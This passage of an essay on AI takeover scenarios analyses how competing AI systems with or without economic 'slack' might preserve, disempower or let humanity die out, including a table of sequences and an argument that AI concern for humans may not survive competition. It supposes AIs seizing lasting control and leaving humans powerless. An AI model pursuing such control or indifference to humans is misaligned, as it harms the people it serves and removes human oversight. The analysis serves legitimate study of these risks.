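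| Slack regained after humans are gone | Rivals race hard on Earth, and nobody keeps a reserve | Owners are secure, but no humans are left to support |
| Slack lost for good | Rivals race hard, and no one gains lasting control | Many rivals remain and can seize one another's resources, or expansion-only agents dominate |

If AIs had slack throughout, even slight concern for humans would be enough to save them, because no rival could take advantage of a month's delay. Slack would not save humans if every AI that had it were indifferent to them.

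In the second sequence, AIs that care about humans also have to compete with AIs that don't. An AI that gave half its income to humans while the economy grew a thousandfold would end up with 3% as much as a selfish rival. If protecting humans took that much, the winners would mostly be AIs that had not protected them. Concern for humans is much more likely to survive in an AI that sets aside only a small reserve for them.

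In the first two sequences, humans could be alive and well without being in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. By that definition, humans in a comfortable reserve would be permanently disempowered.

The third sequence is compatible with nearly all of the abundance view's claims about a mature civilization. The AIs might be rich and secure, and might even regret the deaths. An AI with stored records could restore some of the people who died, while one with only DNA could create only new people.

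Losing slack permanently requires much stronger assumptions than losing it temporarily. One or two decades of reckless growth could cause humans to die out, but slack is lost permanently only if competition stays intense for as long as the civilization lasts, even after rivals have had time to merge, make treaties or settle distant stars that are hard to attack. If territory turned out to be much easier to defend than to seize, the fourth sequence would be unlikely, but that would do nothing to prevent the third.
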